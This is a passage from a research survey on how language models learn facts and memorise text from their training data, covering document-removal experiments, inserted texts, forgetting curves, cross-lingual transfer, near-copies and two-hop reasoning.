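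They tested questions from three collections: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and OpenBookQA and SciQ, which cover science. They again chose questions the model had just learned and replaced about 1,000 of the highest-scoring documents for each question. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model and questions | Same data again | Without BM25 matches | Without DPR matches | Baseline |
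|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

The original models had answered all of these questions correctly, but models retrained on the same data answered only 78% to 90% correctly. Comparing the altered models with the originals instead of with these reruns would overstate the effect of removal by 10 to 22 points. The OpenBookQA figures are especially rough because they come from only about 50 questions.

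Removing documents lowered accuracy in every case, but never to the baseline. Exploratory tests suggested that removing twice as many documents per question would have changed little. So the remaining knowledge probably didn't come from documents just below the cut-off in the search results. It may have come from earlier training, from documents that neither method scores highly, or from reasoning about related facts.

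The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each document in a sample of the matches, including some matched by name, had enough information to answer the question. The share that did ranged from 9.8% to 61.3%, depending on the questions and the method. For the herpetology question, GPT-5 accepted a page about zoology degrees that mentions in passing what herpetologists study, but rejected a page on how to tell amphibians from reptiles. Its judgements agreed only moderately with a researcher's own, but they suggest that BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, which fits the larger drops after removing BM25 matches.

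### Texts that survive their own removal

Removing a text should be easier than removing a fact, because a program can search for the exact words, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same text. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, imagines an author who gives a model the first half of his article and gets the second half back word for word. He sues the developer, who hands over 10 trillion tokens of training data. Someone then has to decide how to check whether the article is in the data.

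The usual answer relies on *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. A text is an *n*-gram member of a corpus if at least one of its *n*-grams appears in the corpus. For example, suppose we count words instead of tokens and the corpus contains only "He put the diamond in a box". The sentence "She put the diamond in the drawer" is a 4-gram member because both contain "put the diamond in", but it is not a 5-gram member because they share no run of five words. With a smaller *n*, more texts count as members, so a filter based on membership removes more.

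In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing all *n*-gram matches stops a model from reproducing a text. They trained models of four sizes, from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.

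They then slid a 50-token window along the corpus and deleted any window that shared an *n*-gram with one of these 50-token passages. They deleted only the matching windows, not the whole documents, and trained new models from scratch on what was left. One run of the 1.6-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of eight days on a single Nvidia H100 chip. These are the results for that size:

| Matching rule | Share of corpus removed | Passages the new model still completed |
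|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Any 20 in a row | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Any 10 in a row | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Any 5 in a row | 31% | 1.1% |

The shares were similar for the other sizes. After exact removal, the new model could still complete about 60,000 passages that no longer appeared verbatim in its training data.

Many of these were near-copies. One passage quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the corpus contains other quotations of it with small differences in wording or capitalization. These differences break up the run of matching tokens, so the exact-match rule does not remove the other quotations. In this survey, training on them counts as direct exposure to nearly all of the passage. Experiments that insert altered copies can measure how much near-copies help a model learn a passage.

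Other passages came from website templates. Thousands of pages may share the same paragraph except for a surname or the title of an essay. A model that never saw one of these pages can learn the paragraph from the others and copy the surname from the prompt. This is partly memorisation and partly generalisation, since the model has memorised the template but filled it in correctly for a new page.

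With the strictest rule, most of the surviving examples in the paper are simple patterns, such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet and numbered lists. The model completes these by generalising, so no hidden copy is needed to explain them. The researchers checked this impression by testing whether models trained on other data could complete the same passages, and by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro which passages were patterns. By all these measures, stricter filters left a larger share of patterns.

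One printed example fits neither explanation well. It is a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office, which the new model continued correctly with Jefferson and Madison. Many pages give these names and dates in other layouts, so the model may have learned the facts from those pages and arranged them in the format of the prompt. If so, it reproduced the text from knowledge of the subject, which is possible only because the list, unlike a page of a novel, leaves almost no choice of wording.

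The researchers found no case in which a model had reproduced a passage creatively, meaning without near-copies in its training data or a recognisable pattern. But searching for near-copies took so much computation that they did it for only two randomly chosen passages at each of three filter strengths. They found near-copies for all six, which makes near-copies a likely cause in general but doesn't show how common the other causes are. The passages are also short and come from the openings of web pages, where templates are common. A similar test on the middle chapters of novels would probably find far fewer passages that a model could still reproduce after training without them.

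### How the matching rule affects the conclusion

If a developer deletes the Project Gutenberg file of *The Moonstone* and retrains, the new model may still recite the opening because other websites host the book in different editions. A rule that matches only the Gutenberg file misses those copies. When a rule is too narrow, researchers underestimate the effect of the book's text and attribute to writing about the novel what the model learned from the surviving copies.

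Suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions *The Moonstone* and trains a new model. This removes every edition of the novel, but also the reviews and study guides. If the new model doesn't know the plot, the developer can't tell whether the original model learned it from the novel or from the study guides. When a deletion rule is too broad, researchers are likely to overestimate how much the source itself mattered.

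Searching for documents that contain both names in a fact removes many that don't state the fact and misses those that state it with a pronoun or a nickname. Gottesman and colleagues labelled the mentions of entities in a Wikipedia corpus. Software that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to contributed to 310 million of the about 400 million labelled mentions, although some of those also use the entity's name. They report that searching by these labels worked better than searching for names for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the type of name search.

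Removal rules written for one language also miss documents in other languages. After Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence about a subject, the model answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly for facts it got right in English, and 24.4% for facts it got wrong. A model with no Persian training showed almost no such difference, so easier facts don't explain the gap. Some of the knowledge carried over from English, even though the two languages have different alphabets and share little vocabulary.

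Researchers can reduce these errors by retraining with both a narrow and a broad rule for removing documents, as Nadkarni and colleagues did. If the narrow rule removes only documents that state the fact, the drop it causes is evidence of direct exposure. Any further drop from the broad rule could come from secondary coverage or from statements that the narrow rule missed, so researchers also need to read a sample of the documents that only the broad rule removed. Inserting invented texts avoids much of this work, because researchers know every copy the model trained on.

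## Inserting texts and facts at random

Researchers who insert texts into a corpus can choose at random how many copies of each to add. In an ordinary corpus, a passage with 64 copies is probably more famous than a passage with one, and it may also be simpler or more striking. If the number of copies is random, the passages with 64 copies and those with one will be about equally simple and striking on average, so those qualities can't explain why a model remembers one group better. The passages that get no copies show how well the model does without training on them.

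Many experiments insert invented facts, which a model can't have learned anywhere else. If the researchers also choose each fact independently, the model can't work out one from another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this as a reason for training on made-up biographies. But nobody has written reviews, gossip or essays about an invented person, so these experiments mostly measure direct exposure. They also can't show whether a fact is easier to learn when the model already knows a lot about its subject. Inserting real texts keeps the surrounding discussion, but the corpus may contain other copies of them.

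### Popular and unpopular books at equal rates

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted real texts into the training data of fairly large models. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web pages, with or without the insertions. The inserted texts were passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although only some of these counts were used for the smaller collections.

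Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and they did not lower the models' scores on standard tests. But with so many experiments in one training run, they could still have interfered with each other. To check, the researchers trained three more models, each with only one group of texts, and the results matched those from the shared run.

The book passages, each 1,000 characters long, came from Project Gutenberg. The comparison was between books with more than 5,000 downloads and books with fewer than 100. Passages of both kinds were inserted at the same rates. The models with 1 billion parameters memorised the two kinds about equally well. The models with 8 billion parameters continued passages from popular books word for word slightly more often, and gave them slightly higher probabilities.

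Wei and colleagues had expected a clearer difference, because earlier work suggested that a model memorises a text better when its training data contains a lot of related text, and people discuss popular books more. Unlike the comparisons of existing books, this experiment keeps the model's exposure to each book's own text nearly fixed while varying how much other text discusses the book. The result suggests that commercial models recite famous novels better than obscure ones mainly because the training data contains more copies and quotations of the famous ones.

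The slight advantage at 8 billion parameters may not come from secondary coverage either. The researchers removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, but for book passages they searched only for matches of about 90 words, roughly half the length of a passage. Shorter quotations could stay in the corpus, and popular books have more of them. The experiment also randomized the number of copies but not the books' popularity, so popular books may be easier or harder to predict because of their style. A fairer measure would be how much better the model predicts the inserted passages than passages from equally popular books that it never trained on.

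The experiment could also have missed a larger effect. A related test on the unpopular books shows how much the models memorized at each number of copies. The table gives the chance that a model trained on 500 billion tokens predicted a random inserted passage better than a random passage left out of training. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
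|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on none of the passages scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same groups, so the figures for one copy are no better than chance. After one copy, a model remembers so little of a passage that secondary coverage can't strengthen its memory much. After 256 copies, it may remember the passage well whatever else it has read. An effect of popularity would be easiest to see at about 16 copies for the larger model and 64 for the smaller.

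The amount of memorisation detected also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in one of the larger models, the probabilities showed some memorisation at 4 copies, while exact continuation showed it only at 16. Neither measure tests knowledge of a book's plot, which reviews and study guides should improve most. Commercial models are also trained on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The advantage for popular books appeared only in the larger models, so it might grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

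The chat logs test, on a small scale, whether models can learn a fact that the text only hints at. Each log came from a conversation between two paid online workers, who each played a character from a short written description. Wei and colleagues inserted the conversations under random usernames and left out the descriptions. The models did little better than chance at picking the right description from ten when given a username. Their best result at picking the right username from ten when given a description was 34%, with 64 copies of each chat. Some hints were broad, such as a user saying they hate country music when the matching description has them cringing at it. So the models learned only a little from indirect evidence, even after many repetitions.

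### Spacing and forgetting

The same number of copies left a weaker memory when the corpus was larger, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Sixteen evenly spread copies would be about 3,000 training steps apart in the 100-billion-token run and about 15,000 in the 500-billion-token run. A count of relevant documents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the corpus.

Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the texts. In six more models with 1 billion parameters, the researchers inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw them in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one that saw them in the last quarter memorised more than a model with copies spread throughout. In saved checkpoints, memorisation of even the passages with 256 copies began to fade once the copies stopped. This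 fits the recency effect in the Pythia models.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked learning and forgetting step by step. They continued pretraining OLMo checkpoints on the usual data, with short fictional passages added, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. In one version of the experiment, they inserted each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, they worded each of the ten insertions differently, and in a third they inserted each passage only once.

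The researchers then measured the log probability of the right ending for three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences. For all three, the log probability rose soon after each insertion and then fell part of the way back. The gain was largest for copied sentences and smallest for combined ones, and it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. However, a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each insertion than one trained on 170 billion, so further training apparently doesn't help a model learn more from the next passage.

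To measure forgetting, let *B* be the log probability before the first insertion, *P* the peak after the last one, and *L* the value some steps later. The share of the gain that the model has kept is

*R* = (*L* − *B*)/(*P* − *B*).

If the log probability rises from −10 to −6 and later slips to −7, the model has kept 3/4 of the gain. Chang and colleagues found that between *t*₁ and *t*₂ steps after the peak, this share falls by about

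*a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁).

Forgetting therefore slows down over time. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A higher *a* means faster forgetting. These are the values for the checkpoint that had trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Sentence tested | Same wording each time | New wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 |
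| Combined from several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Identical copies produced larger gains at first than reworded ones, but the model forgot them faster, so the two had reached a similar level by step 2,000. Across all three checkpoints, forgetting was slower with new wording in seven of nine comparisons.

Chang and colleagues use these curves to explain why models fail to learn rare facts. If a fact comes up again before the last gain has disappeared, the gains add up until the model can produce the fact. If the interval between appearances is longer than a threshold, each gain disappears before the next, and no amount of further training will help. Training with a batch one sixteenth the usual size shortened the estimated threshold by a factor of dozens, so whether a model learns a fact would depend on how developers train the model as well as on how rare the fact is.

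The gains and losses are well measured, but the threshold is a hypothesis. A falling straight line on a logarithmic scale must eventually reach zero, but a model's memory of a fact might level off first. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found this levelling off in the larger Pythia models, and Gottesman and colleagues' model learned some very rare facts. Rare facts are probably harder to retain for the reason Chang and colleagues give, but a sharp cut-off seems unlikely.

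### Facts that a model can recite but not report

A model can memorise a biography without being able to answer questions about the person. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthplace, a university and a long identification code. With just 16 copies, one of the 8-billion-parameter models could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. The models could continue a biography with the right identification code but couldn't produce the code from the name alone.

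Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found an extreme version of this in 2023, in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Each biography stated these facts in six sentences, always in the same order. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on one biography per person, repeated 540 times. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

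The model could predict the details in the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large did no better, even with 1,350 repetitions. Varying the text helped far more than repeating it:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
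| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple program to read the details off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the program could hardly read the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the text before it, such as a birth date followed by a university and a degree subject. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. Birth dates came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them, which supports this explanation. After the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the program could read nearly every detail as soon as the name appeared.

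This failure is probably rare for well-known facts, which people state in many different ways on the web. The web also contains plenty of questions and answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. However, about four fifths of the entries in that mixture were questions, far more than in any ordinary corpus. The failure is most likely for an obscure fact that appears only in copies of a single page. Counting documents would overstate how well such a fact is supported.

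Wei and colleagues tested rewording at a larger scale by replacing the repeated biographies with paraphrases. When the prompt contained everything except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in choosing that detail fell from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on as many exact copies. The benefit depended on the model's size and on the test, since the 1-billion-parameter model couldn't generate the details at all. After training on paraphrased exam questions from MMLU, both models scored no better than chance on the original versions.

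Within a fixed amount of training, showing a fact in more varied text isn't always better. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols placed in a stream of meaningless filler. They varied how many of ten kinds of filler each fact appeared in, while keeping its total number of appearances about the same. They then tested the models on each fact in kinds of filler it had never appeared in.

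When a fact had appeared in only one or two kinds, the models often failed to recall it in a new one, even with more training, except when the facts always occupied the same positions, which gave the model another cue. High variety slowed learning but worked best in the end. Facts with intermediate variety were ahead after about 3,000 steps, and the high-variety ones had caught up by 16,000. If the same holds for language, a rare fact that appears a few times in very different contexts might do worse than one with moderately varied wording, but these models are far too small to settle that.

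### How celebrities help with people described once

Text about famous people can also help a model learn about obscure ones. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people to the training data. These "celebrities" each had five biographies with varied wording and order, while the original people still had only one. They then trained the model to answer questions about the celebrities and tested it on the original people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

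The celebrities' biographies contain no information about the people described only once, so they provide neither direct exposure to facts about those people nor secondary coverage of them. Instead, they seem to teach the model to attach details to a name, which it then does for everyone. Behnia and colleagues found something similar. They took the parts that convert symbols to numbers and back from a model trained on varied data, and held them fixed in a new model. The rest of the new model could then learn to recall facts from data with little variety.

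The celebrity biographies helped only if they resembled the others. Replacing the celebrities with general text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but not its answers about the people described once. The model also needs some direct exposure to a fact to benefit from similar text, which may be why Nadkarni and colleagues saw no improvement when they replaced the documents about a fact with similar ones about other entities.

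Still, it makes it harder to tell which data gave a model a piece of knowledge. A search for an obscure person's name would find the one biography but miss thousands of other biographies that the model needed in order to use that one. Deleting pages about famous people might even make a model worse at answering questions about people those pages never mention.

### New facts about familiar names

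Real names differ in how often a model has already seen them, a difference that invented facts avoid. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, gave three finished models further training on updated Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, half of them very frequent in the Dolma corpus and half less frequent. After each pass through the articles, they tested the models with ten questions about each entity. They conclude that the models briefly learned about many of the frequent entities and barely learned about the less frequent ones.

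Much of this contrast comes from how they define learning. An entity counts as learned when the model's answers contain, on average, at least 60% of the words in the correct answers. The less frequent entities started further below that line. At each model's best checkpoint, the average gains for the two groups were about the same:

| Model | Frequent entities | Less frequent entities |
|---|---|---|
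| OLMo 7B | 49% to 56% | 33% to 42% |
| Llama 8B | 60% to 63% | 44% to 47% |
| Llama 1B | 38% to 50% | 22% to 33% |

OLMo's results with the basic training method give some support to the researchers' reading. After two passes, its score had risen by 6 points for the frequent entities and by only 2 for the others. By the tenth pass, the scores for both groups were 6 points below where they started.

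The less frequent group also wasn't rare. Every entity in it appeared in at least 1,000 documents, and it included Rafael Nadal, Theresa May and Ed Sheeran, so the study compares famous entities with even more famous ones. It also trained only a small set of added parameters, so the results may not carry over to pretraining.

The evidence about repetition is stronger. Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model on only the 100 main articles for 100 passes. Its score peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%, below the 30% it had scored before this training. Meanwhile, the model's predictions of the articles' text improved and then levelled off, so a developer who watched only those predictions would have missed the loss of knowledge.

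## What an indirect exposure is worth

Suppose a model has trained on one copy of a passage and on fifty translations, altered copies or summaries of it. Those fifty texts may have taught it as much as dozens of extra copies would have, or nothing. To find out, researchers need an exchange rate, the number of indirect exposures that teach a model as much as one direct exposure. They have measured this rate for only a few kinds of text, and it varies greatly between them.

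### The same fact in another language

A page that states a fact in Arabic is direct exposure for a question asked in Arabic, but it helps with the same question in English only if the model can transfer the fact from Arabic to English. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much such pages help with questions in another language.

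They used language models to write 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and language they generated 200 to 300 short documents, including advertisements and forum replies, and five questions with four possible answers. They then split the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each group had a different combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in English and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in Arabic. Finally, they mixed the documents into a corpus that was half English and half Arabic, trained a model on it from scratch, and fitted this equation to the results:

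accuracy in English = *a* + *b*₁ × English exposures + *b*₂ × Arabic exposures.

Here *b*₁ is the accuracy gained from each English exposure and *b*₂ the accuracy gained from each Arabic one. If *x* English exposures are worth as much as *N* Arabic ones, then *b*₁*x* = *b*₂*N*, so *x* = *N* × *b*₂/*b*₁. One Arabic exposure is therefore worth *b*₂/*b*₁ English ones, and as a percentage this is the equivalence score:

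score = 100 × *b*₂/*b*₁.

A score of 100% means the model learns the fact as well from text in the foreign language as from text in the language of the question, and 0% means the foreign text doesn't help. The researchers calculated the score in both directions and averaged the two.

The score was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, 1,000 Arabic exposures are worth about nine English ones. On English questions alone, 1,000 English exposures added about 49 percentage points to accuracy, while 1,000 Arabic ones added about 0.3. The score was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters. These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each figure comes from a single training run.

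The equation also fits a straight line to a curve. Accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and levels off near 1,000, roughly like a logarithm. A straight line makes the first English exposures look less valuable than they are, so it overstates how many of them would match a small gain. Gaber and colleagues also tried

accuracy = *b* + *k* log(English exposures + α × Arabic exposures + 1),

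where α is the exchange rate. This fitted the data better and gave 0.15% instead of 0.9%, or one or two English exposures for every 1,000 Arabic ones. The researchers prefer the straight line because the three parameters of the curve can offset one another, which makes α hard to pin down. It seems safest to read their score as a comparison of gains: 1,000 exposures in one language raise accuracy in the other by about 1% as much as 1,000 exposures in that language itself.

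To find out what blocks the transfer, the researchers trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. The word "spice", for instance, had a different token number in each copy. The score was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, both indistinguishable from zero. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. When matching tokens shared half of the numbers in their lists, the score rose to 82.7%, and with almost complete sharing it reached 99.0%. So separate tokens are enough to stop facts from transferring between two otherwise identical languages.

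The researchers then replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the small model's score from 0.9% to 12.6% and the large model's from 5.9% to 12.5%. With a scrambled dictionary, which shares tokens but not meanings, the small model scored only 3.0%. The logarithmic curve gives 0.49% for the small model after translation, still about three times its figure for ordinary Arabic.

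Oji and colleagues found that some knowledge did carry over from English to Persian. The two results are compatible. Oji and colleagues used real facts, some of which may have appeared thousands of times on English pages, so even a low value per exposure could add up. A developer who deletes a fact in one language can't assume that the model won't learn it from the rest of the corpus, especially if the fact is popular.

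### Copies with a few words changed

Near-copies help much more, at least with remembering a text's wording. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) generated passages of 100 tokens each and continued the pretraining of four small models on a random half of them. They measured memorisation by how reliably they could tell from a model's probabilities which passages it had trained on.

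For each passage in the training half, they inserted one exact copy and nine altered ones. They then repeated the training with exact copies only, to find the number that gave the same level of memorisation. Suppose that number is seven. The nine altered copies have then done the work of six exact ones, so each is worth 6/9, or about 0.67 of an exact copy. These are some of their results:

| Change to the passage | Value of one altered copy |
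|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The ranges for replaced tokens cover all four models, while the other figures are for one of them, GPT-Neo. The range for paraphrases covers three paraphrasing programs.

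Paraphrases did badly even though they kept the meaning. A copy with 15 random tokens in it was worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, although random tokens often make nonsense of a passage. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token runs with the original were worth the most. Memory for wording therefore seems to depend mainly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning. If so, a plot summary should barely help a model recite a novel, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that popular and unpopular books were about equally easy to memorise at equal rates. But the models were small and had finished most of their training before they met the passages, and Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

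These values apply only to wording. A model can learn to answer factual questions far better from varied paraphrases of a biography than from identical copies.

Near-copies also matter for copyright traps, which are invented passages that an author hides in a text to test later whether a model trained on it. A 100-token trap must be repeated about 1,000 times before a model memorises it well enough for the test to work, but developers routinely remove exact duplicates from their corpora. In an earlier version of their study, the researchers changed four of the 100 tokens in each repeated copy, which makes duplicates much harder to remove. The score for detecting the trap fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.50.

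Ordinary web text also contains many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each appear about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. From a search of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had an average of about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Each near-copy was worth between 0.6 and 1.0 of an exact copy, so together they would contribute two to four times as much as the exact copies. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few details.

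The earlier version of the study looked at the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. Among sequences that appear between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile, almost 15% had at least one near-copy with a single token changed, and almost 30% had one with up to four changed. For a tenth of the sequences, such near-copies outnumbered exact copies. These figures are underestimates, because the search covered only sequences that the corpus also repeats exactly.

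Near-copies cause some memorisation, which a study that counts only exact copies will wrongly attribute to the exact copies. Near-copies also explain many of the cases in which Liu and colleagues' models could still complete a passage after its exact copies were removed from the training data.

### Facts that no document states

A corpus can imply a fact without stating it. In the hidden-city experiment from *Connecting the Dots*, no document stated that City 50337 was Paris, but the distances and directions together were enough to identify it. The researchers hid five cities this way. GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random among the five. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries.

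In one of four other tasks, the models trained on single tosses of biased coins and were then asked how biased each coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time takes at least 122 tosses with 90% confidence. The models often answered wrongly, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin the model had trained on.

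In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on individual input-output pairs from unnamed arithmetic functions. It could often write the code for the simplest functions, such as adding 14, but had trouble with more complicated ones. It assigned 80% probability to the correct values of hidden yes-or-no variables, compared with 50% for guessing. It did poorly when each set of examples came from one of two functions and the text didn't indicate that there were two.

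GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, without letting it reason in writing, than when they trained it on the examples. So it had probably inferred the hidden facts during training, and wasn't just recalling examples when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on.

These results are impressive, but GPT-3.5 had thousands of distances to work from, and a person with a map could find a city from three or four reasonably accurate ones. The researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that newer models could do better.

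### Joining two facts

A simpler kind of inference combines two facts stated in different documents. "Who is the spouse of the singer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question because answering it means going from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. A correct answer is weak evidence of inference, since many pages mention both *Imagine* and Ono. To avoid this shortcut, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

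Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out the shortcut in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using invented facts. Each of their 693 sets of facts linked a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one set, Russ's spouse was Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact, with the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models how to answer such questions. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

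The models knew the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions if they could write out the intermediate step. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried training the earlier layers of Llama on the first fact and the later layers on the second, so that the model would look them up in the right order, but this didn't help.

When the training documents stated both facts together, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions without written steps. In those documents, the text about Russ also mentions Showing, so the model can learn a direct link between them. Karmim and colleagues likewise found that their models needed training on combined statements.

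The second change was to use a real fact from pretraining for the second step. For example, Llama learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. It could recall the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both facts.

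Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact matters so much. They suggest that two-hop questions are hard because a model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer, but not to use that answer internally to look up another fact. Once the model writes "Hay", it can read the name like any other text. This fits earlier research, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), in which models often identified the middle name internally but didn't use it.

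 The same review, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, notes that these failures vary between subjects and settings.

Newer models are much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on real facts, with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Few documents are likely to contain both facts together. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't improve with every release.

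In ordinary use, models can usually write out their reasoning, and when they did, even older models could combine two facts they had learned separately. Deleting every document that states a conclusion therefore does little to stop a model from reaching it if the corpus still states both premises plainly and the model has a reason to connect them.

### Comparing the values

The table ranks the kinds of indirect exposure by their measured value, as a percentage of one direct exposure:

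| Indirect exposure | What the test measures | Value of one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with 10% of tokens replaced | Wording | 60–65% |
| Paraphrase | Wording | 13–34% |
| Near-copy with half the tokens replaced | Wording | 13–19% |
| Fact in another language, translated word by word | Facts | 12–23% |
| Fact in another language | Facts | 1–6% |
| Many documents that jointly imply a fact | Facts | Not measured |
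| Two facts in separate documents | Joining facts | Not measured |

The order is only rough, because remembering wording differs from knowing facts. The values for other languages come from the straight-line fit, and the logarithmic curve gives values below 1% for English and Arabic.

A document that only hints at a fact probably does very little to teach it to a model. Balesni and colleagues' models learned invented facts from 30 wordings of each. If 50 direct statements would have taught GPT-3.5 that City 50337 was Paris, then each of the 5,000 or so distances and directions was worth at most about 1% of a direct statement. This estimate is a guess based on different models and training methods, and most hints on the web are less precise than a distance.

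None of these experiments measured how much a model learns about a book from a review or a critical essay, but parts of a review resemble things that researchers have measured. A quotation is an exact copy of a few sentences, and a retelling of the plot is something like a paraphrase. Researchers haven't measured how much the rest, such as the critic's opinion of the ending or a comparison with another author, helps a model learn the book's wording or plot.

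Gaber and colleagues' method could supply one. Researchers could invent several hundred short novels, insert each with a random number of copies and a random number of reviews, and fit the same equation with reviews in place of Arabic documents. They would need to fit it once for wording and once for plot, and to separate reviews that give away the answer to a question from those that don't.

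## Skills and rare tasks

Many dangerous capabilities are skills, and a skill, unlike a fact, can't be stated in a single sentence. One sentence can state where Dante was born, but not how to multiply or write a program.

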